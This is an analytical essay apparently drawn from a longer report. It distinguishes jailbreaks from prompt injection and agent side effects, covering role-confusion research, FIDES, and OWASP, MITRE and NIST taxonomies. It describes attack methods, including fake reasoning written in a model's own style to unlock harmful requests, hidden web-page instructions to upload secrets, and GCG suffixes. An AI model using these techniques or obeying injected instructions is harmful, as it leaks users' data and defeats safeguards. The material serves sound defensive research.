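| A user orders an agent to do harm | Jailbreak, if the user disguises the request | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Only if the user lacks permission |

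Everyone agrees about the first case, in which someone asks a chatbot without tools the stop-sign question. The only harm is in the output, so a defence has to act on the model or on its text.

The polite email, by contrast, contains nothing that would trigger a filter for harmful content, and a model has no general reason to refuse to send a file. Siu and colleagues catch it because a stranger gave the order and the user's task didn't call for the action.

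The case is harder if the user has told the assistant to answer the stranger's email with whatever information the stranger wants. Sending the figures then arguably serves the task, so it no longer meets the definition of an injection. The framework's data isolation rule, which forbids sending data to someone without permission to receive it, can still prevent the leak, but only if the company has recorded who may see what.

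The planted document is the clearest example of the difference between content and authority. Say a user asks for a summary of a web page, and hidden text on the page gets the model to write something hateful instead. The user's objective was allowed, so by the formal definition this isn't a jailbreak, even though the output is what safety training is meant to prevent. Willison would count it as both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, since he accepts that an injection can be a way of jailbreaking a model. FIDES wouldn't stop it, because the harm is in the final reply, but a classifier that checks the output might.

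In the fourth case, a user tells an agent to order a forged passport. The harm is a side effect, but the software has no unauthorised source to detect because the order came from the user. FIDES would allow the call if the model made it before reading anything untrusted.

The two definitions of a jailbreak also give different answers in this case. Wei and colleagues require a prompt that has been changed to get past a refusal. Many browser agents carried out harmful orders that nobody had disguised, so under that definition no jailbreak occurred. Siu and colleagues define a jailbreak by its objective alone, so even a plainly worded request can count as one.

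Ordinary access controls can stop some of these orders. Suppose an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent can open the personnel database but the employee can't. Security engineers call the agent in this situation a confused deputy. Giving the agent only the employee's permissions can prevent this, but it can't prevent a fraud that the employee commits from their own email account.

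### One weakness behind both

One argument against a sharp distinction is that jailbreaks and injections share methods. Attackers have used GCG and other jailbreak searches to write injections, and Nasr and colleagues broke defences against both with the same basic loop. Willison himself noted that adversarial suffixes could get past AI systems that try to detect injections. The two attacks also overlap when developers put some safety rules in the system prompt rather than in the model's training, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT's image generator in 2023, because a user who overrides those rules is both injecting and jailbreaking.

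Jailbreaks and agent side effects can share tools and still be different problems. A shared cause inside the model would be a stronger argument that they are the same. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) propose one in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They argue that a model judges who wrote a text largely by how it sounds, and gives less weight to the markers that label it as the user's message or a tool result.

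They tested this with fake reasoning. Before answering, many recent models write a chain of thought in a separately marked part of the sequence, then act on its conclusions. The researchers had another model imitate the target's reasoning style and write a passage concluding that a harmful request was allowed. They added the passage to the request and sent it once, without access to the target's weights.

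The chat test used the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. In the agent test, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions to upload a file of secrets. The table gives attack success rates.

| Test | Without fake reasoning | With fake reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chat: two gpt-oss models and o4-mini | 0–4% | over 80% |
| Chat: three GPT-5 models | 0–4% | 17–52% |
| Agent reading a web page | 0–2%, but 26% for gpt-oss-20b | 56–70% |

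One trick therefore worked as both a jailbreak and an injection. All six models in the chat test came from OpenAI, so other companies' models may respond differently. The chat baselines also include standard-jailbreak figures taken from OpenAI's own reports, so that part of the comparison is looser than a direct test.

The quality of the fake argument hardly mattered. Passages that gave an absurd reason, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for passages that gave a plausible one. Style had a much larger effect. When another model reworded the passages to keep the argument but remove the target's characteristic phrasing, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent.

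To look inside the models, Ye and colleagues trained probes on their activations. They took ordinary web text and wrapped the same passages in the markers for each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Because the passages were identical, a probe could learn only what the markers did to the activations. For a token $t$ with activations $h_t$, they define

$$\text{CoTness}(t)=P(\text{reasoning}\mid h_t)$$

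This is the probability the probe gives that the token is part of the model's own reasoning. "Userness" and "Toolness" are defined in the same way.

The researchers first tested the probes on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The model's real reasoning had an average CoTness of 85 percent with the correct markers and 83 percent with no markers. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside user markers, the reasoning's CoTness was still 85 percent and its Userness was only 2 percent. The probes' training data included no conversations, yet the probes responded to style even where it contradicted the markers.

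The pattern held in 200 real conversations and four open models. When the researchers relabelled user-written text as a tool result, its Userness stayed at 76 to 88 percent and its Toolness never exceeded 20 percent. An agent faces the same mismatch when a command in a web page reads like something its user might type.

These measurements also predicted which attacks would work. In the chat test, the fake reasoning averaged 79 percent CoTness, compared with 68 percent for the model's genuine reasoning. Rewording the fake reasoning lowered its average to 29 percent. Across 626 attempts, half with the original style and half reworded, the attack succeeded 9 percent of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90 percent in the group with the highest.

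For ordinary injections, the researchers wrapped one fixed command in 212 templates. Some templates included a statement that the command came from the user, and others imitated the chat markers of other models. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2 percent in the group with the lowest Userness to 70 percent in the highest. Templates with the statement were 24 percent of the total but made up the entire top 5 percent by Userness. Higher Userness still predicted success among these templates, so the statement alone doesn't explain the result.

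Ye and colleagues conclude that role confusion drives the attacks. Their evidence is strong but incomplete, because they changed the text rather than altering the activations directly, and rewording could affect something besides the perceived role. The models they probed were also fairly small, at 20 to 120 billion parameters.

Willison describes an attack from August 2026 that supports part of their account. Researchers got a model to reason about stealing data, then passed the encrypted reasoning to another model, which was much more likely to follow it than ordinary injected text. Because the second model received the text as reasoning, the attack shows that models trust their own reasoning but doesn't show that they recognise it by style.

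Role confusion also doesn't cover many jailbreaks and many attacks on agents. Ye and colleagues studied chat jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted role, and they point out that chat jailbreaks are a broader group. For example, a request in Base64 doesn't imitate any role. Among attacks on agents, the fake payment instructions that fooled GPT-5 came from a tool and sounded like tool data, so they didn't imitate another role either.

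If a model could identify the source of every token without error, it would recognise the fake reasoning as text from the user or a web page, and it could ignore a command in a stranger's email. But it would be no better at refusing an encoded request, because that request does come from the user. Solving role confusion would therefore remove a large area of overlap between the two problems but leave the rest of the jailbreak problem unsolved.

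The "fix this code" episode also blurs the line between the two problems, because this jailbreak looks more like a question of authority. According to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who read the government's report on Fable 5, the model refused to review insecure code for security issues but complied when testers asked it to fix the code. With some manual work, the testers turned the results into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris regarded this as proper behaviour, because people who defend software need such scripts. Whether the output was forbidden therefore depended on who wanted it and why, so Siu and colleagues' fixed set $\mathbf{O}$ suits software flaws much less well than it suits anthrax.

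### Three official classifications

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, originally treated jailbreaking as another name for direct prompt injection. In *LLM01*, it used both terms for attacks in which a user overwrites or reveals the system prompt. By 2025, SC Media reports, OWASP had widened prompt injection to cover any prompt that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways. According to a summary on a vulnerability site run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, prompt injection is now the general category, and jailbreaking is the type in which the model "disregards its safety protocols entirely". In December 2025, OWASP also published a separate list for agents, which ranks the hijacking of an agent's goal first.

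MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attackers' techniques, has separate but overlapping entries for prompt injection and jailbreaking. Its *LLM Prompt Injection* entry includes a user who types a malicious prompt to get harmful content, which most people would call a jailbreak. Its *LLM Jailbreak* entry also covers prompts, but it includes attackers who fine-tune a model or edit its weights to remove its refusals. Editing weights doesn't inject anything, so jailbreaking can't simply be a subset of prompt injection, which is how OWASP classifies it. MITRE also lists tool use among the possible aims of a jailbreak, which fits the case of a user who orders an agent to do harm.

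In January 2024, Willison complained that the taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, wrongly filed jailbreaking under direct prompt injection. The next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), has more categories for generative AI, which an OECD summary says include direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse violations and the security of AI agents. Cisco explains that a misuse violation is an attacker's goal, to get output that could harm others, and that direct prompting is one technique for reaching it.

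Classifying attacks by goal and technique separately handles mixed cases best. A planted document that produces hateful text can be both an indirect injection by technique and a misuse violation by goal. Under OWASP's scheme, a count of "prompt injections" could include both a user who gets a chatbot to swear and a stranger who empties a bank account, so it would be hard to tell from the total what went wrong or what would have prevented it.

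### What work on injection can take from the 2023 results

Papers on injection defences often cite Wei and colleagues and Zou and colleagues, whose results support the conclusion that an agent's security shouldn't rest on trained refusals. Models learn from examples to ignore commands in tool results, just as they learn to refuse harmful requests. This training can leave gaps that a program like GCG can search for. GCG doesn't require the target output to be harmful, so it can search for text that triggers a tool call as well as text that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing.

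Nasr and colleagues have now provided more direct evidence for the same conclusion by breaking models that developers had trained specifically to resist injections. A new paper on the subject would do better to cite that result than to argue from results on chatbots.

Ye and colleagues give another reason why more refusal training is a poor substitute for tracking authority. If a model is trained to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious but can't tell who is asking, it will also treat its own user's requests as suspicious. The model then makes decisions that belong to the user, based on what looks dangerous. Refusal training works better for requests for the nerve agent instructions because the developer wants nearly everyone to get the same answer.

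The success rates that Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 don't estimate how often an attack would make an agent do something harmful, such as send an email to the wrong person. In their tests, the attacker controlled the text directly after the request, and any reply that attempted to comply counted as a success. Their method, GCG, did far worse when researchers later used it to write prompt injections.

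Jailbreak results also don't test system-level defences. A design like FIDES gives the same guarantee whether jailbreaks succeed 1 percent of the time or 99 percent. A wrong label, a badly written policy or a software bug could break that guarantee, and jailbreak benchmarks don't cover these failures.

Many designs still rely on the model's judgement for some parts, such as the final reply to the user or a detector that screens incoming emails. The 2023 results give good reason to expect these parts to fail when attacked, but measuring how often they fail requires attacks written for them.
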